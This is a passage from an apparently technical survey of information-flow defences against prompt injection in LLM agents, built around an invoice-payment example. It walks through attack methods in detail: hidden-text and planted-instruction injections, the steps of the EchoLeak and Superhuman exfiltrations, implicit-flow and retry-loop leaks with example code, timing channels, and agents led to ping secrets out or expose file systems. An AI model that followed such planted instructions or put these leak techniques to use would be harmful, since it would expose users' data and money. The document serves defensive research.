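The normal setting should have done much better, because it tracks labels and enforces policies, yet it stopped only two more attacks. The researchers traced this to a bug that removed the untrusted label from values the quarantined model extracted from tool results, so the policies let those values through. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure therefore reflects a faulty implementation and is weak evidence of how well labels and policies work when the code is correct.

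Strict mode stopped every attack, but without an attack the agent completed only 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Choi and colleagues discuss a utility figure only for strict mode and plot the other two CaMeL settings on a chart, so it is harder to state how many tasks the agent fails because of labels without strict mode. They also don't explain how strict mode avoided the labeling bug. The labels that it adds from conditions may have made up for the missing ones, or the agent may have stopped before it reached the harmful step. The 0% attack success rate is good evidence that an attack fails when the untrusted label survives, but weaker evidence that CaMeL without the bug would need strict mode to stop every attack.

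### When labels protect the payment

Label tracking works against forged records because it doesn't depend on the model identifying sources correctly. Suppose the search returns Acme's genuine invoice and the thief's email, and one call to the quarantined model reads both. The software gives the answer the labels of everything that went into that call. Even if the model attributes the number to Acme, the record still lists the thief's address as a source and the number is still untrusted, so `pay` stops for approval.

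This protection needs a policy that checks the account argument, and labels that survive every step between the email and the payment.

Accepting only messages from Acme's saved address, the precaution suggested earlier against stray invoices, also works here if code makes the comparison and not a model:

```
mail = [m for m in search_email("Acme invoice")
        if m.sender == contact("Acme")]
```

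The interpreter compares the real `sender` field with the address book, so a forged sender inside a message body has no effect, and the thief's email never reaches the quarantined model. A CaMeL policy could then accept an account number whose only source is a message from Acme's saved address. This check works only with tools that return the sender as a separate field. It doesn't help if the thief has broken into Acme's mailbox, and it relies on the mail service to reject messages that forge Acme's address.

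### Random names and stripped punctuation

Randomization was the least demanding remedy that Choi and colleagues tested. With it, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks when it was not under attack, about three percentage points less than the undefended agent. But 28.7% of attacks succeeded, far more than in the tests on single records.

Most of the surviving attacks added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, when asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a forged one even though its field names had the wrong code. If the user asked the agent to pay everything she owes Acme, the agent could add a forged bill to the total in the same way. Randomization also doesn't apply to text without named fields, such as a Markdown document, and on web pages it fails if the attacker learns the code.

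Sanitization is less practical because legitimate text, such as web addresses and file paths, contains the same characters that attackers use. Stripping these characters made the models answer more questions incorrectly even when there was no attack.

Neither remedy stops the false invoice at the start of this section, because it forges no fields and only states the attacker's account number in the body of an email.

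### Only values that the user stated

Xu and colleagues built CapLite for small models because those models write poor security policies. It puts a stricter limit on arguments. Code sorts the arguments of every tool that changes something, using the tool's description and parameter list. Recipients, accounts, amounts, channels, web addresses and object IDs count as authority fields, but free text, dates and simple options do not. Before the call runs, each authority field must exactly match a value in the user's request or one that she has confirmed, so a request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1.

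The rule covers both an ordinary false invoice and a forged record because it compares the argument with the user's words, regardless of any model's assessment of the email. It also applies to the address in a read-only web request, since fetching an attacker's address can send the attacker data. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that told agents to fetch such an address. It succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defense and in none with CapLite or CaMeL.

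Another of their attacks is closer to the invoice problem. The attacker plants a copy of the record the user means, with a new ID and a name taken from the user's request, along with text telling the agent to use the copy. This succeeded in 49 of 104 runs against the undefended agent, 2 against CaMeL and none against CapLite. The researchers also tried a looser rule, which accepted a record's ID if the record's name matched a phrase in the request. Under that rule, 23 of 103 attacks succeeded. A matching name doesn't show who sent an email, because anyone can title one "invoice from Acme".

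The invoice job shows the drawback of the strict rule. CapLite would ask the user to confirm Acme's account number, the amount of the bill and her accountant's email address, because her request contains none of them. Saving Acme as a payee wouldn't help, because CapLite treats every tool result as untrusted, including results from her own address book, whereas CaMeL can label the address book as trusted. CapLite's plans also can't branch on what the agent reads, so the £500 limit would have no effect. A bill for exactly £500 would pass the check on the amount because that number appears in her request, even though she meant it as a limit.

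Nobody answered CapLite's confirmation questions in the tests, so each one ended the task as a failure. When there was no attack, CapLite completed an average of 28.1% of the tasks across 15 models, slightly more than CaMeL and less than half as many as the undefended agent. The confirmation questions caused only 8% to 12% of the failures, far fewer than the planning mistakes described earlier. People who rarely include account numbers in their requests might see more of these questions.

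Xu and colleagues also tested eight of the models without the check. The agents then completed 31.2% of the tasks instead of 25.6%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded instead of none.

Under CapLite, an email can still influence the date of a payment or meeting and the text of a message. CapLite's rule also trusts everything in the user's request, so it treats an account number in a pasted payment note as one the user stated.

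*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a less restrictive version of the rule. Policies mark the protected arguments, as in CapLite, but a narrow, validated value from untrusted content can still go to one specific destination. An invoice policy might accept the amount if it is a number below £500, and the account if it matches a saved payee. A new supplier's account number would not match, so the user would have to confirm it.

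## Leaks through untaken branches, loops, errors and timing

A policy that checks the account number can stop the thief's payment because the number has to get from the email into the payment call, and its label goes with it. A secret can leave the system without being copied anywhere. Suppose the user adds a condition to the invoice job: "If my balance won't cover the bill, tell Acme the payment will be late." The bank's tool returns the balance with a label that lets only the user read it, and the planner writes:

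```
balance = get_balance()            # only the user may read this
if balance < invoice.amount:
    send_email(to=contact("Acme"), body="Our payment will be late.")
```

The email's body is a sentence that the planner wrote, which anyone may read, and the recipient comes from the address book, so the rule for `send_email` allows the message. Acme still learns that the balance is below the amount of its bill. This is an implicit flow, in which the choice of branch reveals information. Copying the balance into the email would be an explicit flow. The user asked for this disclosure, but a policy that examines only the arguments would also allow one that she never asked for.

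Untrusted data can also influence which tool a model chooses. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The agent normally searched the web and passed the results to a tool that runs code, but a planted search result made it send them to an outside address instead. Software that tracks only variables finds no link between the planted text and the new call, because the influence passed through the model's choice of tool. FIDES covers this case by giving each model decision the labels of everything in the prompt. CaMeL's planner never reads the search result, so in CaMeL the risk is in the program's branches.

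### Normal mode and strict mode

In both modes, CaMeL's interpreter tracks explicit flows, so a value computed from labeled values carries their labels. In strict mode, values computed inside a branch or loop also carry the labels of its condition. *PolicySniff* reports that the CaMeL paper analyzes three indirect leaks: outside requests that depend on a private condition, errors that change what the agent visibly does next, and a timing leak that uses a clock. Strict mode addresses the first two, and the interpreter gives programs no clock.

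In normal mode, the late-payment email therefore goes out. In strict mode, the email carries the balance's label, and because Acme is not a permitted reader, the interpreter stops for the user's approval.

Strict mode tracks integrity in the same way, so it can interrupt legitimate actions. The invoice program decides whether to pay by testing an amount from an email. Any account number it looks up inside that branch becomes untrusted, even one from the user's saved payees, so `pay` stops for approval. This helps explain why Choi and colleagues' agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks in strict mode.

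### The assignment that never runs

Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it executes an assignment to that variable, so an assignment in a skipped branch doesn't change any label. Garby and colleagues don't say which mode they examined, but they describe CaMeL as blocking an email sent directly from a branch whose condition depends on a secret, which is how strict mode behaves.

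Their program reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. Adapted to the invoice job, with a threshold of £1,000, it looks like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp:            rich = False
if rich:           send_email(to="<outside address>", body="yes")
```

The table traces it for two balances. "Private" means that only the user may read the value.

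| Line | Balance of £3,000 | Balance of £200 |
|---|---|---|
| `rich = True` | `rich` is true and public | `rich` is true and public |
| `tmp = True` | `tmp` is true and public | `tmp` is true and public |
| `if balance > 1000: tmp = False` | the assignment runs, and `tmp` becomes false and private | the program skips the assignment, and `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | the program skips the assignment, and `rich` stays true and public | the assignment runs under a public condition, and `rich` becomes false and public |
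| `if rich: send_email(...)` | the condition is public, so the email goes out | no email goes out |

In both runs `rich` ends up public, and its value shows whether the balance is above £1,000. The leak occurs because a monitor that only follows execution cannot label a variable when the program skips its assignment. With the larger balance, `rich` keeps its value only because `tmp` is false, and `tmp` is false only because of the balance. The interpreter doesn't label `rich`, because the assignment on the fourth line doesn't run. With the smaller balance, the program skips the assignment to `tmp` on the third line, so the interpreter doesn't label `tmp`.

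Garby and colleagues credit this example to J. S. Fenton, who described it in 1974, and to Dorothy Denning, who put it into conventional code in 1976. Other researchers rediscovered it decades later.

The first of two standard ways to close the gap is to examine the code before running it, find every variable that either branch could change, and give them all the condition's label, whichever branch runs. SPA does something similar when it traces each step's conditions before a plan starts. CaMeL's interpreter could do this too, because it has the complete program in advance.

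The second is a rule called no-high-upgrade, which Garby and colleagues credit to Austin and Flanagan. It stops the program when code under a private condition tries to change something public. With a balance of £3,000, the program would stop at `tmp = False` and send no email. It sends none with a balance of £200 either, so the recipient learns nothing. But someone who can see whether the program finished still learns one bit about the balance.

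Garby and colleagues apply the second rule in LLMbda, their formally verified language for agents, and extend it to the model's conversation. In their example, a program tells the model that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that *x* is true. Finally, it asks the model for *x*. The answer would reveal the secret, even though the program never showed the secret to the model. LLMbda blocks the second message because a private condition would change a public conversation.

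An attacker who can only send email cannot add this program to a CaMeL agent, because that requires a route into the planner's prompt, such as a pasted note or a tool description. Even with such a route, the lists of permitted readers would stop a program that emailed him the balance itself. The untaken-branch program gets around that protection and leaks one bit at a time, because the body of its email is the public word "yes".

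A planner could also write a simpler version by accident:

```
late = False
if balance < invoice.amount: late = True
if not late: send_email(to=contact("Acme"), body="Payment is on its way.")
```

Setting a default and then overriding it is ordinary programming style. When the balance covers the bill, the program skips the second assignment, `late` stays public, and strict mode allows the email. When the balance is too low, no email goes out, so Acme can tell whether the balance covers the bill by whether it receives the email.

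The gap also affects integrity labels. A variable can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value. This causes the gap in Multi-CaMeL's rule for messages between agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave fixing it to future work.

### One bit for every retry

The second leak that Garby and colleagues describe is outside the interpreter. When a CaMeL program fails, an ordinary Python loop returns the error to the planner and prompts it for a new program. The interpreter tracks labels only within a run, and the loop doesn't carry them over to the next one. The planner can therefore learn whether the policy blocked the last attempt, and its next program starts with clean labels.

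Learning whether the policy blocked a run reveals one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of that size because it is difficult to prevent and one bit is usually of little use. The retry loop makes the leak serious because it lets a planner ask a new yes-or-no question on each attempt.

Suppose the user's balance is a whole number of pounds below £1,048,576, which is 2^20, so that 20 binary digits are enough to write it. An attacker who controls the planner could get the number as follows:

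1. The first program tests the first binary digit of the balance. If the digit is 1, the program tries to email the balance to an outsider, and the policy blocks it. If the digit is 0, the program fails for an ordinary reason, such as dividing by zero, so that the loop continues.
2. The planner sees which kind of failure occurred and writes a program that tests the second digit.
3. After 20 runs it has all 20 digits. It writes the balance into the next program as a constant, which the interpreter treats as public because it came from the planner, and emails it out.

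CaMeL's limit of ten rounds means one request reveals at most ten bits. This reduces the possible balances from 1,048,576 to 1,024, and a second request could test the remaining digits. CaMeL also censors error messages before the planner reads them, which could make the two kinds of failure harder to tell apart, but Garby and colleagues note that this censorship has no formal guarantee.

An honest planner would not write these programs, but it can still leak one bit of information. Suppose the accountant's summary draws on a document that only the user may read. The policy blocks the planner's first program, so its second emails the accountant to say that no summary is available. The planner wrote that message, so it has no restrictive label, but it was sent only because the policy blocked the first program. The accountant can infer that the job involved something he was not allowed to see.

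The simplest fix is to never retry, as SPA does, and Peters-Gill and colleagues say Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak the same way. But a small programming mistake then fails the whole task.

Garby and colleagues kept retries in their agent, Randori, but moved them to a practice phase. The planner tests and repairs its program on invented data, where an error cannot reveal anything about the user. The finished program then runs once on the real accounts, which also prevents a retry from repeating an action, such as paying Acme a second time. Information-flow errors don't occur in the practice phase, so a program can pass it and still be blocked when it runs on real data.

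### Loops, errors and delays

An observer who can distinguish *N* outcomes of a run learns at most log₂ *N* bits from it. Two outcomes give at most one bit, and 1,024 give at most ten. Recovering all of a *b*-bit secret therefore takes at least *b* / log₂ *N* runs.

**Loop counts.** Tallam and Miller describe a program that sends the same harmless request a secret number of times. The request contains no private data, but the server's log shows how many arrived. If the program made one request for each pound of the user's balance, a single run would reveal all 20 bits of the balance, though at one request per second it could take 12 days. A program with one loop for each decimal digit, each calling a different address, would need at most 63 requests.

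In the invoice job, this could happen by accident. If several of Acme's bills are in dollars, the program might look up the exchange rate on a public website once per bill, and the website's operator could count the bills. Normal mode would allow these requests, but strict mode would block them if the list of bills were private, because everything in the loop would carry the list's label.

**Errors.** Tallam and Miller point out that an exception, an error that interrupts a program, reveals one bit if it occurs only when a secret meets some condition. The original invoice program has this leak. It calls `pay` and then emails the summary to the accountant. If `pay` raises an exception because the balance is too low and the program stops, the accountant gets no summary and can guess that the payment failed, even though he was never allowed to see the balance. A program with several points where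 it might stop, each followed by a visible action, reveals more than one bit.

**Timing.** CaMeL's interpreter has no clock, so a program cannot measure its own delays. But a program could still leak a secret by sending two public requests to an outside server and waiting between them for a time that depends on the secret, since the server can record when each request arrives. Model calls take an unpredictable amount of time, which would hide small differences in the delay.

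It would not hide the time a person takes to answer a question. Suppose the user has saved Acme's account, so the agent pays bills under £500 at once and asks her about larger ones. Acme can tell from the delay which branch the program took. If the limit is a whole number of pounds below £1,024, Acme can find it with ten genuine bills of well-chosen sizes. It can then keep its bills just below the limit, as branch steering requires. Labels may not protect the limit at all, because it comes from the user's message, which Costa and colleagues treat as public by default.

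The table shows how quickly each channel could reveal the 20-bit balance. The figures are upper limits because they assume that the observer never misreads an outcome and that each run tests a new part of the balance.

| What the observer sees | Distinguishable outcomes | Bits per run | Runs for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email arrives or doesn't | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| The policy blocks a run or doesn't | 2 | 1 | 20 |
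| The program stops at one of three points, or finishes | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| A delay of 0 to 70 seconds, in ten-second steps | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 to 15 identical requests | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 to 1,048,575 identical requests | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 |

### What FIDES lets through on purpose

FIDES has two similar openings, which Costa and colleagues describe openly as compromises.

FIDES doesn't track secrets through control flow that depends on data, so it guarantees only explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, take the same approach.

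The FIDES confidentiality policy allows this kind of leak. Suppose the planner inspects the answer to "does the balance cover the bill?" The conversation now carries the balance's label, so any text that the planner writes for the accountant is restricted too. But the summary is already in a variable with its own label, which lets the accountant read it. The policy checks the label of the message but not the label of the decision to send it, so the planner can send the summary if the answer is yes and withhold it if the answer is no. The accountant then learns the answer from whether the summary arrives.

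Costa and colleagues say that an observer may learn "limited information" in this way. Garby and colleagues are more concerned, because a program can be written to leak efficiently through its control flow. A FIDES planner could ask 20 yes-or-no questions about the balance and make one of two harmless public calls after each answer, which would reveal all 20 bits in one run. The limit of five uses per variable in Foerster and colleagues' tests would reduce this leak to five yes-or-no answers, leaving 32,768 possible balances.

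The second relaxation lets a policy use the type in a FIDES label to accept a value from a small set, such as a yes-or-no answer or a fixed list of options. If a model sorts a supplier's email into one of eight categories, the email's author controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the result.

That limit applies only to a single value, because FIDES combines labels by taking their join, and the join of a label with itself is the same label. After the planner has inspected 20 yes-or-no answers, its conversation is still labeled as carrying one yes-or-no answer, although it contains 20 bits. If the planner then wrote out the whole balance, that text would have the same label, and a policy that released private yes-or-no values would release it too. To prevent this, the policy would have to check the argument's type or count the answers across the run.

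The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm. In the earlier example of the £5,000 bill, one false "true" was enough to release the payment. Costa and colleagues kept this option switched off in their benchmark runs, so their results don't measure how safe it is in use.

Garby and colleagues object that both relaxations are hard to audit. When a value passes, a reviewer cannot tell from that run whether it was an intended exception or a leak. LLMbda instead requires the program to mark each place where it treats untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find them all. The reviewer still has to judge whether each exception is safe.

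### Evidence and proposed fixes

The untaken-branch and retry leaks are worked examples, and neither Garby and colleagues nor Tallam and Miller attacked a deployed agent. *PolicySniff* measured a related leak on research equipment. A program sharing a graphics processor with a model inferred from timing which of two approval settings was in the model's prompt. The target was not a CaMeL or FIDES agent, and it is unclear whether anyone has used a side channel against a deployed agent of this kind.

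Tallam and Miller propose fixes for loops, errors and timing but report no tests of them. Two of the proposals, strict mode for loops and removing precise timers, overlap with what CaMeL already has. Their paper is a useful list of gaps but a weak guide to earlier work, because it gives the wrong reference for CaMeL and its abstract says that CaMeL "omits side-channel concerns", which conflicts with the analysis that *PolicySniff* describes.

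For loops, they suggest three measures:

- **Switch to strict mode** whenever a loop's length depends on a secret, and block calls in it that change something or ask the user about them. Their own example would probably get past this, because its repeated request only fetches a page.
- **Cap the number of repetitions.** A cap of 15 leaves 16 possible counts, or four bits per loop, but a program with five such loops could still reveal 20 bits. The cap would also stop an honest program from handling a sixteenth bill.
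- **Combine the repeated calls into one.** This hides the number of calls, but the size of the combined request may still reveal it. A single request for exchange rates on 12 dates is longer than a request for three, unless the software pads every request to the same length.

Tallam and Miller suggest that tools return a result marked "ok" or "error" instead of raising an exception. In the invoice program, a failed payment would then no longer stop the summary from being sent. But if the program emails Acme only when the result is "error", the leak through the exception becomes an implicit flow. Result types therefore still require the system to track conditions correctly, including for branches that don't run. They also recommend giving the success and error paths the same structure and timing, which would be hard when one path pays a bill and the other doesn't.

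For timing, they suggest padding sensitive operations to their longest possible duration, adding random delays and running tool calls on a fixed schedule. Padding comes from cryptography, where an operation takes a fraction of a second and has a known maximum duration. An agent's slowest step may be waiting for its user, so to hide whether she had to approve a bill, it would have to delay every payment for as long as she might take to answer. Random delays of a few seconds would not hide a wait of several hours. A fixed schedule is more practical. If the agent released all payments at six each evening, Acme could not tell an automatic payment from one the user approved that afternoon, though a bill she left until the next day would still stand out.

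These fixes reduce how much each known channel can carry. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may not be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complex ways. A planner controlled by an attacker can look for any channel the designers missed, while an honest program leaks information only by accident.

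## Misleading the user through text alone

The attacks described so far work through a tool call or through something an outsider can observe about one. An attacker can instead target the person who reads the agent's answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as enforcing security policies on tool calls, which do not include the agent's answer to the user.

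Costa and colleagues made this choice deliberately. They treat the answer as inconsequential, so FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls. They add that developers who disagree can check every action the planner proposes, including the one that ends the run and returns the answer.

Suppose the user in the invoice job also wants to read the summary, so the planner adds a line to its program:

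```
show_user(summary)
```

A thief emails the user an ordinary-looking Acme invoice with one extra sentence, which says that Acme's payment system has a fault and gives the thief's own phone number as a support line to call before paying. The quarantined model summarizes the email correctly, including the number, and the software shows the user the summary. She calls, the thief gives her "corrected" bank details, and she sends the money from her own banking app, which the agent's policies don't cover.

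The planner can't catch a misleading summary, because the design prevents it from reading the text. In Willison's two-model pattern and in FIDES, the planner inserts the summary into the answer by variable name, just as it passes data to a tool. This isolation protects the planner, but it also means the user may be the first to read the answer critically.

### False statements and instructions to the user

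The quarantined model faithfully repeats the thief's false statement. The thief can also make the model misreport what it reads. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the model to produce an empty summary. A stranger's email in the same search results could also make the summary leave out Acme's real bill or describe it as already paid.

The attacker can hide such an instruction from the user. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes an attack in which researchers sent an email with extra white text at font size zero. A person opening the email would not see this text, but an AI summarizer could read it. The text told the summarizer to ignore the visible message and summarize the hidden one.

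AgentDojo includes a text-only attack in which instructions planted in travel data direct the agent to recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues don't count its successes as real injections, because the attack changes only the text of the answer. With label checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted 14 successful travel attacks against a simpler version of FIDES that can't inspect variables, and the researchers excluded all of them. They excluded some attacks for other reasons, such as a harmless calendar entry that the policy allows. They give no breakdown, so the results don't show how often text-only attacks work.

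An attacker can also address instructions to the user. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a line, styled as a system message, that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent's summary repeats the line, the user may obey it. She is a more useful target than the agent because she can forward files and move money without going through the agent's checks. A false summary can also prepare her for a later approval request. If she has just read that Acme changed banks, an unfamiliar account number will look right.

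The accountant can be misled too. The rule for `send_email` checks that he is allowed to read the summary, but not whether the summary is true. The email comes from the user's address, so he may trust it more than he would an email from a stranger.

### Answers that send data when displayed

Some text can harm users even if they don't believe it. Many chat interfaces render Markdown, a simple formatting notation, as links and images. A web address can contain data, so a link to an attacker's server can leak a secret when the user clicks it. An image is worse because the browser normally fetches it as soon as the answer appears.

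The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, exploited the flaw with a single email.

1. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the person receiving it and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not flag it.
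2. They made the email long and divided it into sections on many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it in answer to many different questions.
3. When it did, the instructions made the model put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The page let the browser load images only from a list of approved sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the data reached the researchers' server through Microsoft's own domain.

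The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved. The email could also include an instruction not to cite it as a source.

This attack was a demonstration by researchers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch that May. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. He also writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. However, Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says organizations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would presumably have kept this email out. Aim Security was selling protection against such attacks, so its claims about their novelty deserve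 some caution. Willison (2025), whose post has the same title as Ravia's, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

A similar flaw appeared in an email product some months later. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that when a user asked Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail, an email containing injected instructions made it send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's Google Form. The product allowed images from a Google domain, and Google Forms on that domain saves data sent in a web address. In both products, the approved sites included one that would pass data on to strangers. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

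Neither product used CaMeL or FIDES, and separating the models would have reduced the damage. In the invoice job, the quarantined model reads only emails that match "Acme invoice", so it could put the details of Acme's genuine bill into an image address, but not the rest of the mailbox. Those details would still leak if `show_user` displayed images.

It could also happen at the accountant's end. The `send_email` rule treats him as the only recipient, but if his mail program loads images, the image's host also receives data. FIDES has a rule that blocks messages containing untrusted links, but for email, Costa and colleagues also let the call through whenever the planner's decision to send is trusted. Under those rules, the accountant's summary would go out with the link, because no outside text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues argue that a disclosure chosen in a trusted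 context can be assumed intentional. Here the user intended to send a summary, but an attacker added the link.

### What labels can do about the answer

Software can show untrusted links as plain text and refuse to fetch images whose addresses came from untrusted data. This doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it would stop data leaks through links and images however the attacker worded the email. A less restrictive version would treat each image as a message to the site that hosts it and apply the ordinary reader check. The host of the attacker's image is not a permitted reader of Acme's invoice, so the check would block the image. Approving whole domains is weaker, as the attacks on Copilot and Superhuman AI showed.

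**Marking untrusted text.** Costa and colleagues point out that the text of a successful text-only attack still carries its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the user. If the planner uses a variable to include an email summary in its reply, the software can mark exactly the characters it inserted. The interface could then show the planner's own sentences in normal type and the summary in a box headed with the sender's real address. If the planner has read the email and written the summary itself, the software can only mark the whole reply.

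A policy could refuse to show the user any untrusted text, but Costa and colleagues say this could significantly reduce utility. Their classification of AgentDojo's tasks gives some idea of how much. The agent needs a quarantined model to process text in 90% of the travel tasks and in between 37.5% and 47.5% of the tasks in each of the other three groups, though not all of that text reaches the user. Under such a policy, a user who asked for a summary of an untrusted email would not receive it.

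Labels can also help an agent choose between sources. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password reset link from the mailbox, which may also contain an attacker's link. FIDES failed the task because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that returns only links from trusted addresses and might infer the valid domains from the request.

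None of these measures can check whether a statement is true. A label records where text came from, so a genuine email from Acme could be labeled trusted even if it contains a mistake, while an accurate email from a new supplier would be labeled untrusted. Most mail comes from outside, so most summaries would carry the same warning, and a user who sees it on every legitimate invoice has little reason to look more closely at a false one.

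For a routine job, the planner can avoid free text altogether. The quarantined model could return only a number and a date, and the program could write the sentence:

```
invoice = quarantined("get amount and due date", mail,
                      returns={amount: number, due: date})
show_user(f"Acme has billed £{invoice.amount}, due {invoice.due}.")
```

This excludes support numbers and images, but the thief can still choose a false amount. The method also doesn't suit a user who wants to know what an unusual email is about.

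### Auditing the output

Tallam and Miller propose a final check that would scan each of the agent's responses for suspicious web addresses, contradictions with the business task and phrases meant to override instructions. The software would display or execute only the responses that pass.

They report no test of this audit. The only figure they give is that language-inference models can detect "contradictions and malicious phrasing" with over 90% accuracy on benchmarks such as MNLI. MNLI is a general test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It contains no attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how well the models detect them.

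Even if an auditor did reach 90% on real summaries, most of its warnings would be false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 summaries are malicious, and the auditor misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would catch 9 malicious summaries and flag 99 honest ones, so one warning in twelve would be correct.

The false support number would probably still pass, because real invoices often include a phone number and calling it doesn't contradict the task. The check on web addresses might not have stopped EchoLeak either, since the image's address was on a Microsoft domain. Like a prompt screener, an auditor built on a language model could also be prompt-injected.

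An audit could still help by comparing a summary with its source. If the auditor read only the text visible to someone opening the email, it could notice that a summary based on hidden text doesn't match. It would be safest to keep the untrusted label on a summary that passes. Costa and colleagues mention that a document's label could be upgraded after a classifier clears it, but warn that relying on probabilistic detectors can dilute the guarantees.

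### Whether the threat model should include it

Costa and colleagues say they do not protect against attacks that only alter text, because these attacks neither change the planner's actions nor violate confidentiality. CaMeL's designers appear to take the same position. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, a blog post summarizing the CaMeL paper, lists text-to-text attacks among those CaMeL was not meant to address and says users must still reject phishing emails themselves.

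This is a reasonable limit for a system whose guarantees concern actions. The user could have opened the thief's email herself and read the same false number, and no rule about data flow would have told her it was false. This argument is strongest when the summary is faithful to the email. It is weaker when hidden text replaces the visible message, or when a stranger's email changes what the summary says about Acme's email, because she would then have been better off reading her own mail. A summary may also remove clues such as an odd sender address. The argument does not cover images that send data to outsiders when loaded, because these violate confidentiality. If the interface loads such images, the answer becomes a channel to outsiders, and a confidentiality policy should treat it as one.

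Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output. Kim and colleagues go further and treat the final answer as a privileged output. Their system, PFI, raises the same kind of alert for an answer that contains untrusted data as for a risky tool call. The alert would help if the user recognized a suspicious source, but for a summary it has to show her the untrusted text, so she would see the support number before deciding whether to allow the answer. By default, PFI also treats all tool results as untrusted, so almost every summary would raise an alert.

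How much the dispute matters depends on how often people act on manipulated summaries. Neither side measured this, since Costa et al. and Kim et al. tested agents rather than people. Tallam and Miller state that over 30% of users click on seemingly harmless links containing attacker-controlled keywords, but the paper they cite, judging by its title, compares machine-learning methods for detecting phishing. Even a reliable click rate would not directly show how often people act on manipulated summaries, because they may trust a summary from their own assistant more than a link from a stranger, and calling a phone number takes more effort than clicking.

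## Actions and flows the policy does not cover

Costa and colleagues deliberately left the agent's answer out of FIDES's policy. Other gaps are unintended. The software enforces only the rules in the policy, which cover particular tools and arguments. The invoice job has two rules, one for `pay` and one for `send_email`.

### A tool without a rule

Suppose the bank also offers a `save_payee` tool, and the planner decides to store Acme's details for next time:

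```
save_payee("Acme", invoice.account)
pay(account=payee("Acme"), amount=invoice.amount)
```

Nobody wrote a rule for `save_payee` because it moves no money. If the software allows any tool that has no rule, `save_payee` can copy a thief's account number from his email into the payee list. The next line reads the number back from that list, which the user labeled trusted, so `pay` accepts it without approval even though the rule for `pay` is correct.

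*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar oversight in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without asking. A planted instruction in a code file made the agent read secrets such as API keys and then `ping` an address that contained them. The computer's lookup request for that address carried the secrets to the attacker's server.

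Developers can avoid this kind of gap by blocking every tool that has no rule, but then the agent can't use even harmless tools until someone writes rules for them.

### Fields that a rule ignores

A rule can also cover the right tool but check too few of its arguments. Many companies receive all their customers' payments in one bank account and use the reference to match each payment to a customer. A thief who is also an Acme customer could send the user a fake Acme invoice with his own customer number as the reference. The planner takes the account from the user's saved payees and the reference from the email. The rule for `pay` checks only the account, so the payment goes to Acme and settles the thief's bill. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this kind of value substitution within-tool hijacking.

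The payment reference can also leak data, because the payee sees it on a bank statement. Acme could plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model copy a line from the user's other emails about Acme into the reference. The `pay` rule does not check who may read the reference, although the `send_email` rule does check this for messages.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested the leak in a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Planted text told the agent to include a secret in a request to the same service. They compared several controls on two sets of tasks, which included 8 and 24 attack-free runs.

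- A sandbox with no network access stopped every attack, but only 6 of the 8 honest runs and 12 of the 24 succeeded, because the agent couldn't upload anything.
- When software outside the sandbox sent requests to approved destinations, the honest uploads worked again, and so did the leaks.
- A further check blocked any request that contained a complete line from a secret file. All the honest runs succeeded, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

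In a much smaller follow-up, a rule that required the upload to exactly match an approved text blocked both attack runs, but it also rejected both honest reports because of their formatting. A version that allowed for formatting differences blocked both attacks and accepted both honest reports. These studies used one local model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is. For the invoice job, the planner could take the reference from the user's saved record for Acme, and a rule could require the reference to be trusted.

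### Permitted steps that combine into a forbidden result

Each call an agent makes can satisfy its rule while the whole run does something the user would have forbidden. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an attack on Devin, an AI software engineer. A malicious web page made the agent start a local web server that exposed its entire file system. The agent then used a testing tool to open that server to the internet and sent the address to the attacker. Starting a server and opening a port are both ordinary steps in testing software.

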